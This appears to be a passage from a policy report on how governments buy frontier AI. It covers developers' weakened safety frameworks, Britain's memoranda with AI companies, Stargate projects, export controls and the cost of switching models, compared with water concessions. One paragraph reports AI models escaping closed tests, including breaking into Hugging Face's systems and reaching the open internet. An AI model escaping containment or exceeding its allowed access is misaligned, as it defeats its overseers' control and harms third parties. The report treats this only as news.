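OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and a major revision in April 2025. Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023 and version 3.0 in February 2026.

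| | OpenAI, 2025 revision | Anthropic, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped or weakened | No longer tracks persuasion as a severe risk. May relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. | No longer promises to pause on its own whenever its safeguards fall behind its models' abilities. |
| Added | Separate reports on whether safeguards are good enough. | Regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. |
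| Kept | Testing for biological, chemical and cyber risks, and for AI that improves itself. | Safeguards against helping people make biological and chemical weapons. |
| Stated reason | Other policies are better suited to persuasion. Rivals' releases could change the level of risk. | If careful developers pause and others don't, the world could become less safe. |

OpenAI said that before using its new flexibility to relax a requirement, it would confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly what it was doing, and check that doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

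The Anthropic change is the more serious of the two because the promise to pause was the part of the policy most likely to cost the company money. The new reports give outsiders more to read but don't limit the risks they describe. Version 3.0 came out the same week as Hegseth's ultimatum, but the pause pledge wasn't part of that dispute.

Competition between developers explains these changes better than governments' dependence on those developers does. Both companies gave their rivals' behaviour as a reason. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly said in February 2025 that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too. In the bargaining model, a provider saves money by dropping a condition. Here each company also fears falling behind a rival that never accepted the condition, and this pressure would exist even if no government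 bought any models.

New knowledge probably also explains part of the change. Developers wrote their first frameworks before they had much experience testing for dangerous abilities, and some early thresholds proved hard to measure. But companies drew different conclusions from similar evidence. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own.

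### What developers tell outsiders

The evaluator METR got unusually close access to Anthropic in autumn 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

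Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. That is a plausible safety reason and also a commercial one, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered without seeing the redacted text. METR was still able to publish its conclusion, and it separately criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration, so the public got a correction that the company's own report hadn't provided.

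The public has a similar problem with CAISI's assessment of Fable 5. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the model's safeguards before and after the June changes and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Earlier that month, CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings, so the public learned of its assessment from Anthropic, the company being assessed. The assessment may well be accurate, but a developer has little reason to announce an unfavourable one.

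Developers sometimes disclose incidents that make them look bad. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that two of its models had escaped a closed test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, so OpenAI might not have been able to keep it secret for long. In September, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests.

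Most public buyers never obtain a promise of disclosure. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kim and Kesari (2026) classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Of these provisions, 77% were boilerplate, such as indemnity clauses. Only 5.3% dealt with transparency, including audit rights and duties to report, 3.0% with cybersecurity, and 2.4% with fairness and accountability.

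These percentages amount to about 200 provisions on transparency, or slightly fewer than one per contract, and about 90 on fairness and accountability. The count doesn't measure how strong each clause is, and one good audit right could be more useful than ten vague duties to report. The contracts also cover many kinds of AI system, not only frontier models. Still, many of these states never had a right to information that they could lose through renegotiation.

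Gaps of this kind can last a long time. A larger set of state AI contracts, compiled by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, averaged seven years in length. More than four in five came through a shared purchasing programme, in which one state negotiates terms that others adopt, so a clause missing from the original may be missing from the other states' contracts too. Kim and Kesari argue that the chance to add such terms largely disappears once a contract is in force.

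Dependence on a supplier can't explain every omission, though. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a system it had bought to detect benefit fraud, and wrongly accused more than 34,000 unemployed people. The contract had no meaningful provisions for algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent audits. In 2022, Michigan replaced the system with one from a different company, under a ten-year contract expected to cost about $78 million. The state could have asked the new supplier for all three protections, but the new contract also lacked meaningful provisions for them.

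## What leverage have states without a frontier developer of their own?

The US government can restrict an American developer's models by law, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026. Most other governments buy frontier AI from foreign companies and have no comparable power over them. Britain has more leverage than most because it is a large market, has an experienced testing body in its AI Security Institute, and has signed agreements with three leading developers.

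### Britain's three memoranda

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI, signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. All three are voluntary and not legally binding, and none affects what Britain buys later.

The earliest is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). The two sides agreed to explore how AI could help people find government information and services online, and to continue Anthropic's research with the institute on AI systems' abilities and security risks. Some of this has happened. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for jobseekers.

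OpenAI's commitments are vaguer. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) mostly lists what cooperation "may include", such as a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute. OpenAI might also take part in AI Growth Zones, areas where the government is trying to speed up data centre construction. DSIT says civil servants were already using one of OpenAI's models in Consult, a tool that sorts the public's responses to government consultations.

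Google DeepMind offered the most on safety. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company agrees to give the AI Security Institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to share information on signs of accelerating AI progress. British scientists also get priority access to its research tools. The memorandum is the only one of the three with an end date, 36 months after signing. The institute and the company have since started joint research on monitoring models' written reasoning and on AI's economic effects (AI Security Institute, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*).

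None of the three texts requires a developer to hand over a model before release, report a safety incident or publish test results. "Priority technical access" might include access before release, but the memorandum doesn't specify this. So Anthropic broke no term of its published memorandum when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute before launch. OpenAI, whose text is vaguer, shared GPT-6 Astra. The institute may have more precise unpublished agreements, but the wording of the public ones was a poor guide to which company would share its models.

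In return, Britain offered developers no money and no preference in government purchasing, so it has nothing to withdraw if one stops cooperating. Its main leverage is that developers want skilled testers to examine their models and want good relations with the government of a large market.

### Stargate UK

OpenAI helps governments obtain local data centres and customised versions of ChatGPT through its OpenAI for Countries programme. At the programme's launch, OpenAI (2025) said that partner countries would also invest in expanding Stargate, its data-centre project, and that it would coordinate the deals with the US government.

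The British version, Stargate UK, was a partnership between OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Nscale, a British data-centre company. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) said the company would "explore offtake" (paying to use the capacity) of up to 8,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time. That wording left OpenAI free to take none, but the UK government described the plan more firmly, saying that the first phase "will see OpenAI take up to 8,000 GPUs".

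Two months later, DSIT's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) offered data centres in the zones priority for grid connections, faster planning decisions and possible public co-financing. From April 2027, data centres in the North East, where OpenAI had named a site at Cobalt Park, could also get up to £14 off each megawatt-hour of electricity. A 500-megawatt data centre running at full power all year would use about 4.4 million megawatt-hours, so it would save up to about £61 million. The plan doesn't make any of this support conditional on testing models or reporting incidents. The discount would in any case go to the data centre, which might belong to a company like Nscale that has no control over how OpenAI tests its models.

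On 9 April 2026, OpenAI paused the project, saying it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs*, 2026). Ministers disagreed about the cause. One replied that energy pricing and regulation hadn't changed since the government announced the zone, and that Cobalt Park was talking to other possible customers (Parallel Parliament, *AI Growth Zones*, 2026). Another said the pause was part of a wider change to Stargate worldwide, and that OpenAI was doubling its London staff (Parallel Parliament, *Capital Investment*, 2026).

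OpenAI's pause of Stargate UK may have been a bargaining move. In Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*, Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of government IT, suggested that OpenAI might want clearer government support, but he also thought it was limiting its risks before selling shares to the public. OpenAI's complaint about regulation mainly concerned copyright. In late March, the government declined to give developers open access to copyrighted works for training. There is no sign that OpenAI won a concession by pausing. The electricity discount dates from five months before the pause, and ministers mostly repeated existing policy.

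OpenAI could pause the project at little cost because it had built nothing. Computer Weekly found no planning applications or construction for new data-centre capacity at Cobalt Park. In July, the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*).

A second project ran into trouble in October, when Microsoft pulled out of a deal to lease computing capacity from Nscale at a planned data centre in Loughton, near London (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions*, 2026). Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026) reports that the grid connection had been delayed until the 2030s, though Nscale says it remains committed to the site. A host government can therefore lose an investor by failing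 to supply power, even without a dispute over rules.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) got much further, but it also contributed far more. In May 2025, it and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, is building the campus, which American companies will help operate. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* said the first 200 megawatts should start running in 2026.

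The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for American chips and other technology, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). It will match each dollar it spends on the Abu Dhabi campus with a dollar invested in US AI infrastructure (Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025)). If Emirati investors paid for the whole first phase, they would have to invest another $30 billion in the United States.

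The UAE can't freely choose who uses the campus. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the computing power is for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The two governments will cooperate on vetting customers, and the UAE promised strict measures to stop others from obtaining the technology. The United States set these security conditions for its own protection. The announcements by OpenAI and the Commerce Department mention no duty for OpenAI to let Emirati officials test its models or to tell them about safety incidents.

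Even the benefits for residents are unclear. Axios reported that the UAE would secure ChatGPT Plus, a paid subscription, for its entire population. OpenAI promised only to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", which could mean the free version.

War caused the largest revision so far. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times' sources said that by September officials were planning to spread most of the campus across several sites and perhaps put some of it underground. The first phase was still expected to continue with added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

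OpenAI has since deepened its ties with Abu Dhabi, signing four agreements there in November that cover work ranging from government permits to investments by the state fund Mubadala (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A developer may listen to a large investor when it wouldn't listen to an ordinary customer, but the investor would also lose money by punishing the developer.

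### What each side can lose

A state's bargaining power depends on what each side would lose if the deal ended, which varies a lot between types of deal.

| Type of deal | The state could lose | The developer could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Software subscription | A tool its staff use every day | Future payments |
| Testing memorandum | Early access to new models | Free expert testing and official goodwill |
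| Data centre where the developer rents space | A major tenant, and the jobs and tax it would bring | Whatever rent it has committed to pay |
| Data centre the developer owns | New investment in the site | The building, grid connection and part of the chips' value |
| Data centre the state or a local company pays for | Much of its investment, if chips or models stop coming | Computing capacity it would have to find elsewhere |

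A state that only buys software is the most exposed, because the supplier can end the service remotely and has no local property for the state to threaten. If a company has built its own data centre in the country, most of the exposure shifts to the company, as in the obsolescing bargain, where a host state gains leverage once a foreign investor has built something it can't move.

Suppose a developer spends 100 on a data centre, 60 on chips and 40 on the building, cooling and grid connection. Once it is running, the centre is worth at least 100 to the developer. If the host government then introduced a new testing duty, the developer could ship the chips abroad and sell them for 45, but it would lose the other 55. It would accept any duty that cost less than 55. If it instead rented a data centre and could end the agreement by paying 5, it would leave over a duty that cost more than 5.

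The data centre owner's weak bargaining position may not last, because AI chips become outdated within a few years, much faster than water pipes, and a data centre needs regular new investment to stay useful. A developer that thinks its host country has treated it badly can keep using the old chips there and install the next generation in another country.

In Abu Dhabi, the host's side owns much of the fixed investment. A half-used campus would hurt G42 and its backers, while OpenAI would mainly lose capacity. This reverses the usual obsolescing bargain, because the host has paid for the campus and foreigners control the technology it needs.

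### When a host changes the rules

A host government that changes the rules after a foreign company has invested may have to pay compensation. Many investment treaties let a company from one country bring a claim against the other country's government before an international tribunal, without going through that country's courts. The company usually has to show that the government took its property without compensation or treated it unfairly, for example by breaking a specific promise the company had relied on.

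Azurix, the American company that abandoned its water concession in the province of Buenos Aires, brought a claim against Argentina under the investment treaty between Argentina and the United States. In 2006 a tribunal rejected its expropriation claim but found that the authorities had treated the company unfairly, and awarded it about $165 million.

General rules that protect the public are easier to defend. In 2016 a tribunal rejected a claim by the tobacco company Philip Morris against Uruguay over health warnings and other limits on cigarette packaging. A law requiring every large developer to test its models would probably be fairly safe from such claims for the same reason. A duty aimed at one company would be riskier, especially if the government had promised in writing not to impose it.

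Withdrawing financial support can also lead investors to bring claims. Spain lost a series of cases to foreign investors after it cut payments it had promised to solar and wind projects. Britain's electricity discount is due for review in 2030, which should make it harder for an investor to argue that the government had promised it permanently.

These treaties matter less for the deals in Britain and Abu Dhabi than for data centres elsewhere. The United States has no such treaty with Britain or the UAE. An American developer could invest through a subsidiary in a country that has one, but a tribunal may refuse to hear the case if the company set up that arrangement when a dispute was already foreseeable. Philip Morris lost a case against Australia on that ground in 2015. Nscale is British, so it couldn't use a treaty against Britain without a foreign owner who qualified. OpenAI had no data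 centre at Cobalt Park to lose, and tribunals don't usually treat an ordinary software sale as an investment.

The protection in an investment treaty may help a government attract a data centre, but the risk of a claim under the treaty may discourage it from adding a safety-testing duty after the centre opens. The government can avoid much of this problem by setting the duty, and reserving the right to update it, before the developer starts building.

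Investment treaties don't protect a state that is only a customer. If a foreign supplier cuts off a British agency, the agency has whatever remedies its contract provides.

### The developer's home government

A third party can end either kind of deal. In June, the US Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models through an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and to providing access to them.

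Local hardware doesn't guarantee a foreign government access to an American model. OpenAI promoted Stargate UK as "sovereign" capacity for uses "where jurisdiction matters", such as critical public services and national security. A data centre in Britain would help keep British data in the country. But a civil servant in London is still a foreign person even if the model runs in Newcastle, so an order like the one in June could stop the developer from serving them. The contract would probably not help much, because contracts commonly excuse suppliers when the law prevents them from delivering.

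The courts might not uphold such an order. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports doubts about whether export control law lets the government dictate who may use AI systems. But a challenge could take months, and a foreign agency would be without the model in the meantime. DW reported that the restriction stunned allies, who saw it as an American "kill switch". If these allies respond by buying elsewhere, American developers will lose sales, which gives Washington some reason to use this power sparingly.

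The home government can also put pressure on a host over the laws it passes. Britain and the United States announced a Tech Prosperity Deal in September 2025, and American companies pledged £31 billion of investment alongside it. The deal soon stalled, partly over Britain's online safety rules and its 2% tax on the revenue of large digital companies. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes how the United States threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes, and Britain then said it was willing to discuss its own. Britain has kept both the tax and the online safety law so far. But a government considering a binding duty on AI developers has to expect the same kind of pressure, even if the developers would accept the duty.

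### The available alternatives

The simplest protection is to use more than one developer. The June restriction covered only two of Anthropic's models, so an agency that also had a contract with OpenAI or Google could have moved its work. An agency with two suppliers has to test and maintain two systems, and may get smaller discounts because it buys less from each. A second supplier gives much less protection against the US government, which has authority over all the leading developers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google LLC of Mountain View, California, signed the British memorandum. Mistral in France is outside direct American control, but its models are generally less capable than the best American ones.

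**Open-weight models.** An agency can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so the developer can't withdraw the agency's copy, raise its price or change how it works. The best of these models are some months behind the leading closed ones, which matters a lot for finding software weaknesses but may hardly matter for sorting letters from the public. The agency also has to pay for computers and specialists, and do safety checks that a supplier might otherwise do. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so some governments will be reluctant to use them for sensitive work. The UAE may have given up part of this option when it agreed to cut its AI ties with China, though it has developed its own Falcon open models.

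A backup can give an agency bargaining power even if it is worse than the main model. In the earlier example, the agency dropped a disclosure condition worth 20 because leaving its supplier would have cost 50. An open model that its staff had already tested and connected to their software might reduce that cost to 15. The agency could then refuse to drop the condition, and would probably never have to use the backup. But if keeping the backup ready cost 10 a year, the total would soon exceed the value of the condition, and the backup would be worthwhile only if it also protected the agency against price rises or a sudden loss of access.

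**Joint purchasing.** Several governments could negotiate together and offer a developer a much larger order. A developer might refuse one small country's request for incident reports but accept the same request from fifteen. The members would have to agree on terms and timing, and the models on offer could change before they did. They might also drop any condition that one of them didn't care about. If they all relied on the same supplier, an interruption would affect every member at once. The group would have more influence in negotiations with the United States than its members would separately, but only if they kept negotiating as a group when the United States offered some of them better treatment.

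**Domestic capacity.** Britain's Sovereign AI Unit has a £500 million mandate and had backed eleven companies by September 2026 (The Datatech Times, *UK Sovereign AI Unit backs eleven companies with £500m mandate*, 2026). Its mandate is about 2% of the cost of Stargate UAE's first phase, so it can't pay for a developer that competes with OpenAI. It could more realistically support specialised models, or the computers and staff needed to run open ones. Even a state-owned data centre would depend on foreign chips, as the UAE's agreement with the United States shows.

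## How far do findings from roads and water carry over to AI?

A second supplier or a backup model gives a government leverage that a city rarely has over its water company, so the research on concessions could be a poor guide to AI. One way to check is to compare sectors in Guasch's data. The parties renegotiated about three-quarters of the water contracts but only about 1% of the telecoms deals in the same region and period.

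### Why telecoms was different

If Guasch is right that competition kept telecoms companies from threatening to leave, an AI developer should also have little leverage over an agency that can replace the developer's model within days.

The telecoms figure has other possible explanations. Nearly all the deals were outright sales, and a company that owns its network has probably promised the state less than one that must eventually hand it back. Telecoms investors also earned far more than they needed to, so few had reason to complain about their terms. Guasch's data can't separate these explanations from competition.

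Guasch also tested whether the number of bidders affected renegotiation, but the results were inconclusive. This is consistent with hold-up theory, in which rivals protect a government only if it can still switch to them after signing. For AI contracts, the number of bidders may matter less than how hard it is to switch away from the winner two years later.

### What it costs to change models

The extra usage charges from switching providers are small. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared the cost of sending the same long history to two models, one from DeepSeek that had already stored it and one from Qwen that hadn't. At 200,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel, Qwen cost about 26 times as much. The gap came from DeepSeek's discount for stored text, without which Qwen was 44% cheaper. A customer that switches pays the extra only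 the first time it sends each history, because the new provider then stores it too.

Testing, security approval and staff time cost much more, and they depend on what the agency uses the model for. A chat assistant is the closest to telecoms. After President Trump's order of 27 February 2026, the State Department moved its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 within days, according to Defense One (2026). Its staff got a somewhat worse tool, since the new model's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's. FedScoop reported that NASA and the Office of Personnel Management had also stopped using Anthropic's technology or planned to.

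Individuals seem to switch easily too. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 people and found that users routinely used two or three AI assistants. However, the respondents were unusually interested in technology, and none had to move a whole department to a different assistant.

An agent built into casework is much closer to the water case. Suppose an agency uses one to check 200,000 benefit claims a year. If a new model gave the same result as the old one on 97% of them, 6,000 claims a year would still get a different result. The agency would have to find out which model was right on those claims before it could safely switch.

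It would also have to rewrite its instructions to the model. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes moving an application from GPT-4 to newer models from the same company. The instructions grew from a few lines to a page, and the work took significant effort even with purpose-built tests. Moving to another developer's model may be harder. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites research in which instructions written for one model gave substantially less accurate results on another until someone reworked them.

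There seems to be no published figure for what a civilian agency has spent moving a casework agent. The nearest evidence comes from the Pentagon. According to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), Palantir had built many of the workflows in its Maven system with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and had to rebuild parts of the software. Developers stood to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Some staff went back to querying data by hand in Excel, while others delayed the change because they were still building workflows with Claude.

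Developers also retire their own models, which forces customers to switch models even if they stay with the same company. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) puts this cycle at roughly 12 months and says that checking each product by hand is prohibitively expensive in the time available. However, these forced moves can help an agency bargain. Suppose re-testing everything costs 30 when the developer retires a model, and moving to an equally good rival costs 45. For most of the year, the agency would give up the disclosure condition worth 20 in the earlier example rather than pay 45 to leave. When the old model is retired, the agency has to spend 30 anyway, so leaving costs only 15 more and the agency can refuse to drop the condition.

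On a classified network, getting software approved takes longer than installing it. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir who said that swapping the models themselves was simple. But the Pentagon has to remove each connection to other software separately, and any replacement needs a security review. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office on a classified network takes months. She also worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

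In March, Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The move took just over seven months, about one more than the government had allowed. On 10 September, Emil Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved, and that all the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By 5 October, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

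Michael led the dispute with Anthropic and had good reason to present the move as a success. The Pentagon hasn't said what the move cost. The Pentagon also had advantages that most agencies lack. The president had ordered the change, and on 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their models on classified networks (Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). An agency with no other approved supplier might well need the 12 to 18 months that Saunders estimated.

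Seven months is a long time in a war but short compared with a 30-year concession. A developer on a classified network may briefly have as much leverage as a water company, but it can lose that leverage if the government prepares an alternative. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. The Pentagon's unclassified platform now offers three models, since Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini in August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Smaller companies also began getting calls from generals after Anthropic's removal (Stone 2026, *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*).

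### Are coding agents making it cheaper to leave?

AI can do some of the work of moving software. *CIgrate* (2025) used language models to transfer projects between two services that automatically build and test code. GPT-4o took about 14 seconds per project across 153 projects, and developers could often use the results with few changes. This evidence is indirect because the projects weren't moving from one AI model to another. But GPT-4o is far weaker than the coding agents of late 2026, so the time needed to rewrite connections and instructions has probably fallen a lot.

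Private companies switch AI providers when they can save enough. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes how Lindy, a startup, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Unlike a government agency, a startup doesn't need a security office's permission to switch. Coding agents can't give that permission or decide which of two models treats benefit claimants more fairly.

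They may also increase the amount an agency has to move. Palantir had to rebuild the Maven workflows partly because Claude Code had made them easy to build. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that shared standards for connecting models to other software make switching cheaper, but that an agent's stored memory is expensive to transfer. So the cost of leaving could rise even as the price of using a model falls.

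### The other features

Water concessions and AI deals differ in several ways besides the number of rivals. The last column of the table below gives the likely effect of each difference on renegotiation in AI.

| Feature | Water concession | AI deal | Renegotiation in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival suppliers | One per network | Several | Less likely, if the agency can still switch |
| Sunk investment | Mostly the company's | Mostly the agency's, if it buys software | More likely, led by the developer |
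| Contract length | 15 to 30 years | Often about two years or less | Less likely, since the parties can wait for renewal |
| Technical change | Slow | Very fast | More likely |
| Measuring performance | Fairly easy | Hard for safety | Unclear, since duties may lapse unnoticed |
| Regulator | Often absent | Rarely has power over contracts | More likely |
| Who bears the harm | Customers, who usually notice | Often outsiders, who may not | More likely for safety terms |

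Water companies won better terms in most renegotiations, even though cities had leverage over them because their pipes could not be moved. A developer that only sells software is in a stronger position, because the agency makes most of the investment that would lose value if the partnership ended, such as tests, workflows and training.

The evidence on contract length is harder to apply to AI. Guasch found that longer concessions were less likely to be renegotiated, but concessions usually lasted for decades, so this is weak evidence that two-year AI contracts are especially unstable. The timing of renegotiation is more informative. The average renegotiated concession changed 2.2 years after the award, which is about when OpenAI's 27-month federal agreement comes up for renewal.

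Fast technical change gives both sides reasons to reopen a deal, since it can make an agreed test meaningless. But telecoms technology also changed quickly in the 1990s, and the parties to telecoms deals hardly ever renegotiated them. Fast change alone may not lead to much renegotiation if the customer can switch to another supplier.

In Guasch's data, contracts with duties that were hard to value were renegotiated far more often. A vague duty to test an AI model could also lead to renegotiation, or the developer could quietly do less testing. Better measurement may not prevent this. In the formal model in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), switching costs make monitoring less useful, because a customer that finds a fault but can't easily leave has little power to punish the vendor. The vendor then has less reason to prevent harm.

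Firms renegotiated infrastructure contracts less often where there was a regulator. Testing offices such as CAISI don't have a comparable role, because they examine models but don't approve changes to government contracts. Guasch found no consistent effect of a regulator's independence, perhaps because fewer than a fifth of the sectors had an independent regulator.

Another of Guasch's results suggests that the United States may be more exposed to renegotiation than the countries that buy from its developers. Local operators were 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to renegotiate than foreign ones, which Guasch attributes to their closeness to the government. American agencies buy from American developers, while British agencies mostly buy from foreign companies. Guasch also found that governments that had already granted many concessions renegotiated less, probably because they had learned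 from earlier mistakes, but no government has had long to learn from frontier AI contracts.

Lastly, the effects of changing an AI contract may be harder to see than those of changing a water contract. A family whose tap runs dry will complain to the mayor, but a person wrongly accused of fraud may never learn that the developer had stopped testing for that kind of error. Water customers still lost out on average when contracts changed, but the visible harm gave officials some reason to resist the changes.

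### Objections to the comparison

Many AI deals expire before anyone needs to renegotiate them, and an unhappy agency can let its contract lapse, which is a good reason not to apply concession renegotiation rates to AI. The theory is harder to dismiss, because an agency that depends on a developer is in much the same position at renewal as it was during the contract. Developers also sometimes extend short deals, as Anthropic did twice with its one-dollar offer. A lapse may also be worse for safety than a renegotiation, because the old conditions disappear unless someone asks for them again.

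Guasch's sample is also old and comes from one region, where courts were often weak and devaluations ruined companies that had borrowed in dollars. An American developer selling to an American agency doesn't face that currency risk. GI Hub's later study partly answers this objection, since it found a similar overall renegotiation rate among projects from around the world. A better answer is that water and telecoms companies in Brazil and Argentina dealt with the same courts and currency crises, so these can't easily explain why one sector renegotiated so much more than the other.

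The handful of known AI cases can show that a government or developer is able to reopen terms, and by what means, but not how often it happens. If researchers found ten comparable deals and the parties had renegotiated three, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, a range that includes the rates for both electricity and transport concessions. Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the deals as independent, while a single order such as Hegseth's January memo can affect every supplier at once. Journalists are also more likely to report disputes than contracts that run smoothly.

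The standard comparison also tends to miss how much business a company loses by leaving. A water company that walks away from a city loses all its business there, while a frontier developer that walks away from an agency keeps nearly all its other customers. This makes a developer's threat to leave more believable, but it also gives the developer less reason to fight over one contract. The government can still apply pressure through those other customers, as the Pentagon did.

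### Defence suppliers, cloud computing and IT outsourcing

Defence procurement resembles some AI deals more closely than water does. An article in the Cairo Review predicts that leading developers will become more like defence contractors, which are privately owned but have security clearances and must give the government priority in a crisis. In *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement*, Carril and Duggan (2020) found that as American defence companies merged, the Pentagon awarded more contracts without competition and moved from fixed prices towards paying contractors' costs plus a fee. They found no significant increase in the cost of large weapon systems. If AI followed this pattern, the loss of rivals would first shift more of the risk of cost overruns to the government, and prices might not rise much. The comparison is weakest on bargaining power, since large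 defence contractors depend on government orders far more than frontier developers do.

Cloud computing is a better match for how agencies get their models. Eyre's *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement* notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market, and that providers commonly charge customers a fee to move their data elsewhere. An agency might therefore find it easy to change models but hard to leave the cloud service that runs them. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in its 2025 investigation of cloud services that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. Some customers probably stayed because they were satisfied, but such a low rate suggests that having three large rivals doesn't guarantee much switching.

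Government IT outsourcing is probably the closest comparison for an agent built into casework. Moynihan's *Procurement, Capacity and Soverignity* describes how contractors become hard to replace because their contracts are expensive to break, their systems become entangled with others, and officials forget how to do the work themselves. It also quotes Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, who said that agencies added unnecessary Oracle products to their programmes because they feared the company would otherwise sue until the programme stopped. An agency in that position would gain little from having other suppliers available.

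*Digital Era Governance* (Dunleavy, Margetts and colleagues, 2006) tested this more systematically by comparing government IT in seven countries. Performance was generally worse where large suppliers had more power over the government. Britain, which had handed much of its IT to a few companies and kept little expertise of its own, was among the weakest performers. Seven countries are too few to rule out other causes, such as Britain's preference for very large projects.

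## Which terms and institutions make conditions last?

Latin American governments responded to the renegotiations of the 1990s by rewriting their concession laws: Peru in 2008, Chile in 2010, Colombia in 2011 and Mexico in 2012. Most of the new rules make reopening a contract less profitable or harder to do quietly. Several could be adapted to protect safety terms in AI contracts, although they weren't designed for that purpose.

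### How the remedies work

Some remedies make it expensive for a company to break its promises. A contract can set a fine for each missed duty, or it can require a performance bond, in which the company pays an insurer to guarantee its work. If the company fails, the insurer must pay the government, so the insurer has good reason to check the company's finances and competence first. Many countries require bonds, but some are too small to deter reckless bids, according to *Public Private Partnerships for Transport Infrastructure* (Makovsek, Hasselgren and Perkins, 2015). *The Renegotiation of PPP Contracts* (Guasch, Benitez and colleagues, 2014) recommends bonds of at least 15% of the investment.

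A smaller measure is to charge operators a fee for requesting changes and refund it only if the request is justified. This would discourage weak requests. If asking costs nothing, an operator has little reason not to ask every year. Guasch and colleagues don't list such fees among the measures these countries adopted, so there is little evidence of how well they work.

Other remedies change who decides on requests to renegotiate. A regulator that exists before the contract is awarded can judge a request without having to defend a deal of its own, and Guasch found fewer renegotiations where such a regulator existed. Makovsek and colleagues would let an independent regulator decide whether the parties may reopen a contract at all, which no country had done when they wrote.

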